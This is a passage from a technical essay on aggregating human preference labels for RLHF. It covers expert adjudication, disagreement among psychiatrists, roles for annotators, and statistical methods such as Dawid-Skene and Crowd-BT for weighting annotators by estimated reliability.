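An adjudicator who sees the earlier labels and rationales can work faster and is less likely to miss a point that somebody has already made. But the adjudicator's decision is then no longer independent. If four annotators chose A and one chose B, the adjudicator may choose A out of deference, and a project that treats this as an independent opinion counts the majority twice.

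In *Peerify*, the arbiter saw both candidate labels in random order, without the names of the models. This prevents favouritism towards one model but still suggests to the arbiter that one of the two labels is probably right. The arbiter chose a label other than these two in 8% of cases. The study did not compare this with an arbiter who worked without seeing the candidate labels, so it cannot show whether 8% is too low.

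The legal benchmark offers weak evidence that such help affects people's judgments. For most tasks, the students saw only the question, the answers and the criteria. For legal writing, which involves long background documents, they also saw the automatic scorer's reasoning. The researchers considered these pairs harder to compare, yet people agreed on 96% of them in the recheck, compared with 65 to 76% for the other types of task. The scorer's reasoning may have helped them find the right answer, or it may have led them to the same answer whether or not it was right. The samples are small, and other differences between the tasks could explain the gap.

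The evidence an adjudicator reads can matter even more than the earlier labels. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues repeated their procedure with the same two models and 800 claims, but replaced the authors' replies with the text of the paper. The two sets of final labels matched on only 175 claims, or 22%. Chance alone would produce 20%, given how often each label occurs in the two sets. Authors may concede a criticism that their paper leaves open, so two different labels can both be right because they answer different questions. Experts who judge preference pairs face a similar choice of evidence, and a physician who looks up a dose may reach a different verdict from one who relies on memory.

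A reasonable compromise is to have the expert decide twice. The expert first labels the item without seeing any earlier judgments, then reads the annotators' rationales, but not the vote count, and may change the label. The project stores both decisions because the first can serve as an independent vote, and any change shows that a rationale contained something the expert had overlooked.

### Errors that never reach the adjudicator

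Adjudication corrects only the mistakes that cause a disagreement. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 pairs that have a correct answer, each is right 80% of the time, and they err independently. They will both be right on 640 pairs, disagree on 320 and both be wrong on 40. An adjudicator who labels 90% of the disputed pairs correctly will get 32 wrong. That leaves 72 wrong labels, including the 40 the adjudicator never saw.

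The problem grows if the annotators share misconceptions. If each were right 80% of the time and both were wrong on the same 100 pairs, they would disagree on only 200. Agreement would be higher and adjudication would cost less, but even a perfect adjudicator would leave 100 errors in the data.

Liu and colleagues describe a case in which two language models from different companies made the same mistake. The models compared two reports on China's highest-grossing films, both of which correctly gave the top film's gross as 154.46 *yi* yuan. A *yi* is 100 million, so this is about $2.1 billion. Both models read *yi* as a billion, concluded that the figure was made up, and preferred the worse report, although it contained the same figure. A project that showed people only the pairs on which these models disagreed would have kept the wrong label.

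*Peerify* gives a rough idea of how common such errors are. Two people labelled 300 of the claims by hand, and the final labels matched theirs on 271. *Peerify* does not report how many of the 29 mismatches were on claims where the models had agreed. If the error rate was the same with and without arbitration, about 46 of the 480 labels the models agreed on are wrong. Most of these errors would be mild, since 20 of the 29 mismatches were about whether a claim was partially supported, and only three were between supported and unsupported.

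The expert can also check a random sample of the undisputed items, but the sample has to be large. In the first example above, the annotators agree on 680 pairs, so a 5% sample would contain 34 pairs, about two of them wrong. Correcting two labels barely improves the data, and two errors are too few to estimate well how many remain. A project would do better to sample several hundred pairs once, find out which topics contain most of the hidden errors, and send all later pairs on those topics to an expert.

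### How much expertise changes the labels

Paying for experts makes sense only if they choose differently from other annotators and are right more often. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether they choose differently by comparing members of the public with highly educated in-house staff who had gone through several rounds of annotation training. The test used 209 preference pairs on topics such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. The paper calls the staff experts, but their expertise was in labelling rather than in the subjects.

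Both groups could call a tie. They gave the same label to 70% of the pairs and picked opposite winners in 4.5%, or about nine pairs. In the remaining quarter, one group picked a winner and the other called a tie. Most disagreements were therefore about whether one answer was better at all, rather than which one. The study does not report how often two trained annotators agree with each other. If they also agree around 70% of the time, the training may have changed very little.

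Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4 label 85 pairs, mostly ones on which the trained staff and the public disagreed. It agreed with the staff on 64% and with the public on 44%. This is weak evidence that the staff were right more often, because GPT-4 may share their taste. The researchers also compare the 64% with human annotators' 70% agreement with experts, and argue that AI annotators are further from the experts. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4, because they deliberately gave it a harder sample.

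Medical images provide better evidence, because specialists can point to what others missed. *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018) used photographs of the retina from screening programmes. Ophthalmologists graded the severity of diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels of the eye, and the researchers took their majority vote. Retina specialists graded the same images and then discussed their differences until they agreed.

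The ophthalmologists' majority vote detected 83.8% of the cases that the specialists' consensus graded as moderate or worse disease, and correctly cleared 98.1% of the other images. Of the 193 discrepancies the researchers examined, 36% involved microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) that the majority had missed, 20% involved image artifacts, and 16% involved haemorrhages that the majority had misclassified. The study treats the consensus as correct by definition, but these explanations make it credible because anyone with the right training can check them against the images.

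Individually, the specialists agreed with the consensus only somewhat more than the ophthalmologists did (weighted kappa of 0.82 to 0.91, compared with 0.80 to 0.84), even though the specialists had helped to form that consensus. Part of the benefit may therefore come from examining disputed images a second time, which less specialised doctors could also do.

A later study by Schaekermann and colleagues, *Remote Tool-Based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019), tested whether the result depends on who sits on the panel. Five panels of three retina specialists graded the same 499 images. One panel met in person, while the members of the other four took turns reviewing disputed images online until they agreed. Weighted kappa between each online panel and the in-person panel ranged from 0.92 to 0.96. Two of the online panels also used a rubric listing specific features of the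 disease and reached agreement in fewer rounds.

The separate panels reached the same answers partly because their profession already shared a grading scale and everyone could see the damage. Experts may have similar standards and evidence for preference pairs about medication or computer code, but probably not for pairs about the right tone for a distressed user.

### When experts disagree

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, studied that harder kind of case. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that language models wrote for invented users, whose problems ranged from suicidal thoughts to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). After a 90-minute training session with practice ratings, each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

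The table gives the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers. The rest comes from differences between raters and from inconsistency. Values below 0.40 are poor by a common convention.

| Quality | One psychiatrist | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
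| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |
| All ratings together | 0.269 | 0.525 |

The psychiatrists disagreed more about some of the most dangerous topics. Their scores for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts were on average 0.60 points from the panel's mean, compared with 0.46 points for ADHD.

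In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone and was lenient if it could not. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold answer would make the user close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which are unavailable to the model. Phan gave the psychiatrists in his invented example much the same outlooks.

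Psychiatrists A and C disagreed about boundaries. C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. A was satisfied if the answer did not pretend to be therapy and recommended professional help. C therefore scored 92% of the answers as 2, including 163 of the 170 that A scored as 4. If a project sent these answers to only one of the two, the labels would depend largely on which one was available.

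Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values and argue that an average of the scores represents no psychiatrist's actual judgment. They are right about the average, since the average of 4 and 2 is 3, a score neither psychiatrist gave. But a developer can settle this dispute by deciding whether answers must contain the reminder, and anyone can then check whether an answer follows that rule. Deciding how much warmth to trade for caution would be much harder.

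The low correlations also exaggerate how much such experts would disagree about preference pairs. The measure compares differences between raters with differences between answers, so it is low when all the answers are of similar quality. It also counts one rater being consistently stricter as disagreement, although a constant difference in strictness would not affect which of two answers a rater prefers. C gave 92% of the answers the same score on boundaries, so C would have rated about 85% of random pairs as tied on that quality. A and C would therefore seldom have chosen opposite answers.

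The harm scores are hard to interpret because the paper describes 5 as the best score for every quality but treats C's high averages for harm, 4.73 and 4.78, as a sign that C saw the most danger. If 5 is the best score, C considered the answers safer than either colleague did and was not consistently strict.

Other studies suggest that experts' agreement depends heavily on the question. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged how much answers offering emotional support soothed the user, reframed the problem or endorsed the user's view. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing, but only 0.40 for endorsing (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64).

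Detailed criteria can help even people without clinical training agree. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for answers to users with symptoms of psychosis, and the raters who applied them reached substantial agreement. It is not yet known whether clinicians would have given the same ratings, but the researchers plan to use domain experts as raters in future work.

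Expert criteria do not remove all disagreement among experts, however. For *HealthBench*, OpenAI's test of health advice (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), 262 physicians wrote criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations. For 34 criteria that applied to many conversations, physicians also judged whether particular answers met them. In five of seven subject areas, a language model's verdicts matched the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician's matched those of other physicians. That is possible only if physicians disagree fairly often about whether an answer meets a criterion, even one that their colleagues have approved.

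### Three roles for an annotator

These disagreements raise the question of why an expert's label should replace anyone else's. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne argues that the answer depends on whether annotators extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence or exercise authority on behalf of the public. Evidence about a fact calls for different annotators than evidence about what a community believes.

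| | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to choose | People likely to judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge, or a sample of the community | A random or representative group |
| A suitable question | Which answer fits company policy? | Is this answer true? Would most people find it offensive? | Should the system be able to give this answer? |
| When designers disagree with the label | They can overrule it | They have to take it into account as evidence | They have reason to follow it anyway |
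| What disagreement suggests | Noise | Noise about facts, real variety in opinions | Real variety |
| How to combine votes | One winner | One winner for facts, shares of the vote for opinions | A question of fairness, with majority rule as a starting point |

Expert adjudication fits the evidence role best, provided the dispute is about a fact the expert knows. It can also fit the extension role if the "expert" is someone who knows the designers' policy well. It fits the authority role badly. Coyne argues that no annotator has authority over a model merely because of the job. A group can acquire that authority if its members are representative and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions.

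Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation. Descriptive projects ask annotators for their own views and keep the differences, while prescriptive projects give them guidelines to apply regardless of those views. When the researchers tested both approaches on hate speech, annotators with detailed guidelines agreed with each other far more than those who gave their personal opinion.

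Under the prescriptive approach, a disagreement means someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, so an adjudicator has something to correct. Under the descriptive approach, both labels accurately report what two people think, so an adjudicator would falsify one of them by overruling it. Röttger and colleagues therefore advise projects to choose one approach before they start. Many preference projects follow neither approach, because they ask which answer is "better" without saying by whose standard.

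### A drug dose, a long answer and a political speech

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take in a day. One answer gives the usual maximum of 4 grams, and the other gives 8 grams in a friendlier tone. Annotators who prefer the second answer have probably not noticed the error. The correct label depends on a medical fact, so a pharmacist should decide it, however many laypeople disagree. The pharmacist should also cite a reference so that the project team can check the decision.

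The pharmacist is entitled to settle only that fact. If the other answer had told the user to ask a doctor, the dispute would be about whether a chatbot should give doses to strangers. A pharmacist can estimate how many people would misuse the information, but has no special authority to decide how much risk is worth accepting for everyone else's convenience.

Both necklace answers are acceptable. An editor could point out repetition in the long one, and that might change some votes. But if the project wants to know what users prefer, annotators who favour different lengths are all giving correct evidence. The project should follow the descriptive approach, ask a sample of users and record the split. A developer can also decide that its product should give short answers. Annotators then apply the developer's rule, and a senior annotator can overrule anyone who ignores it. The resulting label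 reflects the developer's choice and is no longer evidence of what users like.

The third user asks for a speech in favour of much stricter limits on immigration. One response provides the speech, and the other politely declines to take sides. Experts could check the speech's statistics or tell the developer whether it would be illegal somewhere, but annotators can agree on all of that and still disagree about whether the model should write it. If the developer has a policy on political requests, this is a prescriptive task for someone who knows the policy. If the policy does not cover the case, a senior annotator who decides anyway is making policy without being asked to. The annotator should return the case to the developer, who can write a rule or ask a representative panel.

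A single pair can also require several roles. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the right role for each. For the speech, a fact-checker would judge its accuracy, the developer's staff would apply the policy, and members of the public would say whether they want this kind of help. This requires three labels where most projects collect one, so it makes sense only for disputes that recur often.

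### Experts or a representative panel

The political speech is a clear case because experts have little to add. Many other value questions depend partly on facts, and this is the best reason to let experts decide them. Whether a model should be blunt with a suicidal user depends on how blunt messages affect suicidal people, which a psychiatrist has seen many times and most panel members have not. Experts also know their profession's rules, such as those on confidentiality, and have had years to think about hard cases. A panel member may be considering the question for the first time and, like the survey respondents whom Ghafouri and colleagues discuss, may make up an opinion on the spot.

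But knowing the consequences does not settle how an expert should weigh them. The three psychiatrists had similar training and still differed over whether a cold but safe answer was a success or a failure. The choice of psychiatrist would therefore largely determine the verdict. In most projects the developer would make that choice, and could unintentionally present its own preference as an expert judgment.

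A representative panel avoids this problem because nobody chooses its members for their views. It also gives the people who will live with the model's behaviour a say in it. The panel has to be fairly large to reflect the range of public views. If 10% of people hold a view, a random panel of five has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of including none of them. With 30 members, the chance falls to 4%. If the public is evenly divided on a question, estimating support to within about 10 percentage points takes around 100 people.

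At $0.50 a vote, a panel of 100 costs $50 per item, which is too much for thousands of pairs. It would be better to have the panel decide general rules or a few dozen typical cases, which ordinary annotators then apply to the rest. The developer must also decide whom the panel represents. Users, citizens of one country and people affected by the answers could reach different verdicts on the immigration speech. If the developer adopts only the verdicts it likes, the panel is only advisory.

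Majorities can also be unfair to minorities, and Coyne notes that a project may need to give a smaller group's votes more weight. An expert might protect such a group from a careless majority, but experts have prejudices too, and when a single expert decides, no other votes balance that prejudice.

The two approaches can be combined by having experts brief the panel before it votes. For the suicidal user, psychiatrists could explain what is known about blunt and gentle messages and where their own views differ, and the panel would decide how to weigh the risks. The briefing would need more than one author, since whoever summarises the evidence can sway the vote. Where a wrong answer could kill someone and most of the dispute is about consequences, experts should have the greater say and be able to rule out answers they all consider dangerous. For the immigration speech, experts should only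 check the facts.

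## Weighting annotators by estimated expertise

A project team can count every annotator's vote on a disputed item and give the expert's vote more weight, rather than letting the expert decide alone. How much more a pharmacist's vote should count on a question about doses depends on how often she and the other annotators are right. The team rarely knows these accuracy rates and often has to estimate them from the same votes it is weighting.

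### If the project knows how accurate everyone is

Suppose an item has a correct answer, A and B are equally likely beforehand, and annotators err independently. An annotator who is right with probability p is p/(1−p) times as likely to choose A if A is correct as if B is. To get the odds that A is correct, the project multiplies these ratios for everyone who chose A and divides by the ratios for everyone who chose B. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote, in which each annotator's weight is

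$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. If one 90% annotator chooses A and three 60% annotators choose B, A leads by 2.20 to 1.22 and has a 73% chance of being correct, although a majority vote would choose B. A would still lead if five 60% annotators chose B, since their weights total 2.03. With six, the total for B rises to 2.43, and the chance that A is correct drops to 44%. An annotator who guesses at random has a weight of zero. One who is right only 30% of the time has a weight of −0.85, so a vote for A from that annotator is evidence for B.

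The weights are sensitive to errors in p. If an annotator answers 18 of 20 test questions correctly, a 95% confidence interval for her accuracy runs from 68% to 99%, so her weight could be anywhere from 0.8 to 4.4. If she answers all 20 correctly, the formula gives her infinite weight and nobody can outvote her. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary mistake to everyone's record, which turns 20 out of 20 into 21 out of 22 and gives a weight of 3.04.

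Shared mistakes do more damage. Suppose that on one item in ten, the six annotators at 60% all repeat the same web page, which is also right 60% of the time, and that they judge the other items independently. Each is still right 60% of the time. But six independent annotators of this quality seldom agree unanimously, so when these six do, they have probably just repeated the page. Their unanimous vote for B then multiplies its odds by only 2.3, instead of the 11.4 the formula gives. If the annotator at 90% disagrees with them, she has a 79% chance of being right, but the weighted vote still overrules her.

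### Estimating accuracy from the votes

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that uses only the votes to estimate the annotators' accuracies and the correct labels together. It starts with a guess at the labels, scores each annotator against that guess, uses the scores to improve the guess, and repeats until the results stop changing. Here is one round for five annotators and six pairs, with the majority vote as the starting guess.

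| Pair | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | Annotator 5 | Majority | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A | A | A | A (99%) |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | B | B | B (96%) |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | B | A | A (96%) |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | A | B | B (96%) |
| 5 | A | A | B | B | A | A | A (96%) |
| 6 | A | A | B | B | B | B | A (86%) |

Annotators 1 and 2 match the majority on five of the six pairs, annotators 4 and 5 on four, and annotator 3 on three. Their estimated accuracies p are therefore 83%, 67% and 50%, and the ratios p/(1−p) are 5, 2 and 1. On pair 6, the two votes for A contribute 5 × 5 = 25 and the three votes for B contribute 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. The odds are 25 to 4 in favour of A, so the method selects A although most annotators chose B.

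In the second round, the project scores the annotators against these probabilities. The scores of annotators 1 and 2 rise to 95%, those of annotators 4 and 5 fall to 52%, and that of annotator 3 falls to 36%. The probability of A on pair 6 is now above 99%, which is far more confidence than six pairs can justify. Annotators 1 and 2 agreed on every pair. They may both be accurate, but they may also share a taste, or one may have copied the other, and the votes alone are not enough to tell which.

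The full method is more detailed than this example. It estimates a table of error rates for each annotator, called a confusion matrix, with a separate row for each correct label. If the labels are A, B and "tie", an annotator who avoids committing will have a high rate of ties in the rows for A and B. Write C_tk for the probability that an annotator gives label k when t is correct, and π_t for the overall share of items whose correct label is t. The probability that t is correct for item i is then

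$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

where y_ij is annotator j's label and the product covers everyone who labelled the item.

The extra detail can improve accuracy. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares the methods on simulated votes about product labels, with three, five or seven votes per item. The full method recovered the correct label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting, while a weighted vote with a single score per annotator barely improved on majority voting. When the simulation excluded annotators who were wrong on purpose, the full method's advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. The simulated annotators also made errors independently of one another, which real annotators often don't.

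The method also ignores how hard each item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which sets the probability of a correct label to 1/(1+exp(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time if β is 1, but 55% if β is 0.1. Mistakes on hard items therefore count less against the annotators who made them.

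### Adapting the method to comparisons

Dawid and Skene's method needs several votes on the same item, whereas many preference pairs have only one. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, solved this for rankings by adding one parameter per annotator to the Bradley-Terry formula. Their model, Crowd-BT, assumes that annotator k reports the true-order preference with probability η_k and the reverse otherwise:

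$$P(k \text{ prefers } A) = \eta_k\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(r_B - r_A), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If A's reward is higher by 3, an annotator with η = 0.9 prefers A 86% of the time and one with η = 0.1 prefers A 14% of the time. An annotator with η = 0.5 always has a 50% chance of preferring A, so their votes have no effect on the rewards. Because every comparison involving A helps estimate r_A, Crowd-BT can score annotators even on pairs that nobody else judged. In simulations with 100 items and 4,000 votes, it ranked two items correctly 96% of the time when each pair got one vote, and 79% of the time when 200 pairs got 20 votes each.

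The gains were smaller with real people. The researchers had 624 crowdworkers make 12,728 comparisons of how hard two texts were to read, and checked the rankings against known school grade levels. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of the pairs correctly. Ordinary Bradley-Terry scores reached 68.2% when fitted to all the votes and 66.9% when fitted to majority votes.

Chen and colleagues start the calculation by assuming that every annotator is perfect. This works if annotators are right more often than not. In a simulation where their average accuracy was 33%, Crowd-BT got only 11% of the order right, because it rated the wrong annotators as reliable and produced a nearly reversed ranking. Starting instead from each annotator's score on five questions with known answers raised this to 90%.

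A newer variant multiplies the reward gap by annotator k's competence, β_k, so the probability of preferring A is σ(β_k(r_A − r_B)). Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give an algorithm that estimates the competences and rewards together without known answers. In Crowd-BT, an annotator with η = 0.9 reverses about one answer in ten however obvious the comparison is, which fits carelessness. Mistakes in the newer formula become rare as the gap grows, which fits someone who has trouble seeing small differences. The competence is closely related to the weights for known accuracies. If every gap is 1 and an annotator picks the better answer two times out of three, the best-fitting β is ln 2 (about 0.69), which is also the log-odds weight for that accuracy.

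Neither formula accounts for an annotator who usually clicks the answer on the left. Crowd-BT gives this person an η near 0.5 and loses whatever good judgments they made. In *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) assume that each annotator sometimes judges quality and sometimes reacts to irrelevant features, such as position on the screen, and estimate both tendencies. A developer who counted length as an irrelevant feature and corrected for it would be deciding what users should want, because length is part of the quality for a user who asked about a necklace and wants a quick reply.

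These models score a fixed set of items, but each answer in preference data usually appears in only one pair. The rewards therefore have to come from a reward model, which can learn from many different pairs. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model for simulated robots, along with a trust value for each expert. No two experts had to judge the same pair. An expert who consistently disagrees with the rewards gets a negative trust value, and the model learns the opposite of that expert's choices.

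This method of weighting annotators by estimated expertise only works if reliable experts outnumber those who are consistently wrong. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted votes unchanged, so the data cannot be used to tell which signs are right. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, the method recovered the right signs in about 99% of settings.

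### Weights by topic and the choice of whom to ask

A single weight per person is crude, because the pharmacist who should decide the paracetamol question may know nothing about the Sieve. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) therefore let an annotator's β depend on the two options being compared. They tested this with four artificial teachers, each reliable in a different part of the task, comparing clips of simulated machines.

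| Choice of teacher | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert for each comparison | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The numbers are average rewards over five runs, with standard deviations. The improvement is clear for walking, but the pole results vary so much that five runs are too few to determine the size of the effect. The algorithm was also given the best teacher for each comparison, so the experiment shows how useful this knowledge would be, but not how to get it. Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's area. In preference data, a question about whether an employer can dismiss someone over a prescription drug might be a similar case, since a doctor and a lawyer could each judge only part of an answer.

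Later work added more realistic conditions. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) presents a method that chooses, at each step, the teacher whose answer should improve the reward model most. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and Wray (2023) also account for teachers' different costs, so their algorithm has to decide both whom to ask and when asking is worth the cost.

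The most reliable annotator isn't always the most informative. With β = 5, an annotator prefers A more than 99% of the time whether the reward gap is 1 or 3, so her choices reveal almost nothing about how much better A is. An annotator with β = 1 prefers A 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% when it is 3. Repeated answers from less consistent people can therefore show the size of a difference. This holds only if the formula correctly describes how people make mistakes, and it would be a poor reason to assign laypeople to the paracetamol question, where what matters most is which answer is better.

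Real projects have to estimate each annotator's expertise by topic from the data, and they seldom have enough data. MultiPref's 227 annotators cast about 184 votes each on average. Divided among ten topics, that is about 18 votes per topic, and an accuracy of 75% measured on 18 items has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) proposes using feedback to learn where to divide the topics, instead of fixing the divisions in advance.

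Another remedy is to pull each topic estimate towards the annotator's overall record. For example, if someone is right on 9 of 10 medical items but on 70% of items overall, the project can add 20 imaginary medical items and count 70% of them as right. The estimate becomes (9 + 14)/(10 + 20), or 77%. *PEBS* (2026) applies the same idea, known as partial pooling, to differences in how people use a 0–100 rating scale.

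### Known answers, peers' ratings and predictions

The methods so far infer expertise from agreement, so they can give extra weight to annotators who share a mistake. A project can avoid this by testing annotators on questions with known answers. The best-known version is the risk analyst Roger Cooke's, described in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Experts estimate quantities that the organisers already know, giving a low value they consider 5% likely to be too high, a median, and a high value they consider 5% likely to be too low. If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 test questions about one true value should fall below the low value, nine between the low value and the median, nine between the median and the high value, and one above the high value.

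Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert with counts of 1, 8, 10 and 1 scores about 0.97. An expert with counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6, whose ranges were much too narrow, scores about 0.000001. Cooke calculates each expert's weight by multiplying calibration by a second score for how precise the ranges are, which prevents experts from gaining influence by giving uselessly wide ranges. Experts below a chosen calibration threshold get a weight of zero.

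Annotators could instead estimate the probability that A is better on pairs where the answer is known. This would expose people who are confidently wrong, including someone like the physiotherapist in Perdrix and colleagues' study whose mistaken ideas were consistent. But nobody can write an answer key for the necklace pair, so a project that tests annotators on doses and algorithms should use the resulting weights only for questions of that kind.

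After cross-review, the project can use annotators' ratings of each other to estimate their expertise. In PeerRank, which the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed in 2014 for students grading each other's work, a grade counts more if the person giving it has good grades too. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 rate each other's rationales at 0.9, both rate annotator 3 at 0.2, and annotator 3 rates each of them at 0.5. Annotators 1 and 2 start with an average of 0.7. Weighted by the graders' own scores, annotator 1's grade becomes (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5)/(0.7 + 0.2), or 0.81, and repeating the calculation raises it to 0.82. Annotator 3 stays at 0.2. If annotators 1 and 2 are right, these scores correctly identify the experts, but two friends who share a misconception and rate each other this way would get the same scores.

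The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Dražen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in *Nature* in 2017, can find the right answer even if only a minority knows it. Annotators choose an answer and predict how many others will choose it, and the rule selects the answer that is more popular than predicted. Say that 70% choose the Sieve answer and expect 90% to agree with them. The other 30% know that the Sieve only lists primes, but expect 80% to choose it because it sounds convincing. The average prediction for the other answer is then 13%, but 30% choose it, so the rule selects it.

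| | Sieve answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% for the Sieve) | 87% | 13% |
| Actual votes | 70% | 30% |

The other answer gets more votes than people predicted, so the rule selects it. The rule works here because people who know the answer can predict that others will make the mistake, while people who make it don't realize that others might know better. Bayesian truth serum, a scheme for rewarding honest answers, uses the same kind of prediction. The rule needs no record of past accuracy, but it fails if nobody knows the answer. On questions of taste, it measures only how badly people predict each other's answers. If 30% prefer the short necklace answer when everyone expected 20%, that doesn't make the short answer better.

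### Tests on preference data

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to the helpfulness votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They used the full version with three labels and removed the pairs whose most probable label was a tie. They weighted the remaining pairs in training according to how strongly the reliable annotators agreed. With five equally reliable annotators, a pair split three to two counts about 58% as much as a unanimous one.

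The researchers then trained two small language models on the results, and mostly compared their method with giving every annotator an equal vote. The models in the table were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. The scores are win rates against older versions of GPT-4 on two benchmarks, with those on the first corrected for answer length.

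| Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| Equal votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Equal votes, without the least confident pairs | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Pair weights, without estimated labels | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimated labels, without pair weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Estimated labels and pair weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The full method gained about three points on both benchmarks, mostly from the estimated labels. Across both datasets, both models and three training methods, it raised 32 of 36 scores and lowered the other four. Fifteen of the increases were statistically significant. The largest gains came where ordinary training had performed very badly. With one of the training methods on HelpSteer2, Llama's Arena-Hard score rose from 6.1% to 26.1%, still well below its 36.9% before any preference training.

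It's harder to tell whether these gains come from knowing who is reliable. Estimating annotators' reliability raised the share of ties from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2, so it discarded many more contested pairs than equal voting did. Removing the pairs with the lowest confidence achieved about half of the Arena-Hard gain without estimating anyone's reliability. A better comparison would remove the same number of pairs using only the vote split.

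Another reason for doubt is that HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of votes as if it were one person. They found systematic differences between positions and consider position a reasonable substitute for identity. But if different people fill the same position on different pairs, the scores can't measure anyone's expertise, and the improvement on this dataset may come largely from dropping disputed pairs.

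They also claim that their scores don't penalise annotators who happen to get ambiguous pairs, but the model has no term for difficulty. On an evenly divided pair, every annotator gets about half credit whatever they choose, so a careful annotator with many such pairs will score almost the same as someone who guesses. The researchers acknowledge that scores were also unreliable for annotators with only a few votes.

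### Consistent minorities

The main objection to all these models is that they assume one right answer. Huang and colleagues say that their "latent true preference" is meant only to combine conflicting votes into a coherent signal, not to impose an objectively correct answer. But their model still counts every vote that differs from this preference as an error.

Suppose ten annotators judge many pairs like the necklace answers. Seven prefer long answers and three prefer short ones, and each follows their own taste 90% of the time. The majority label is nearly always the long answer, so Dawid and Skene's method estimates an accuracy of 90% for the seven and 10% for the three. Their votes get weights of 2.20 and −2.20, so when one of the three votes for the short answer, it counts as a vote for the long one. A pair with a seven-to-three split is then treated as if all ten had agreed. Crowd-BT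 and signed trust values would also reverse the minority's votes. Bugakova and colleagues point out that people with a minority preference are neither spammers nor malicious, but a model fitted only to votes can't distinguish them from people who misread the instructions.

The minority also loses influence over questions of fact. If the necklace type makes up a quarter of the data and all ten annotators are 90% accurate on the rest, the three minority annotators agree with the estimated labels 70% of the time overall. Each then has a weight of 0.85 instead of 2.20, and so has less than half the influence on the paracetamol question of a colleague who knows no more about doses. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes how such losses accumulate for users, so that someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a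 model that is wrong for them in all three respects.

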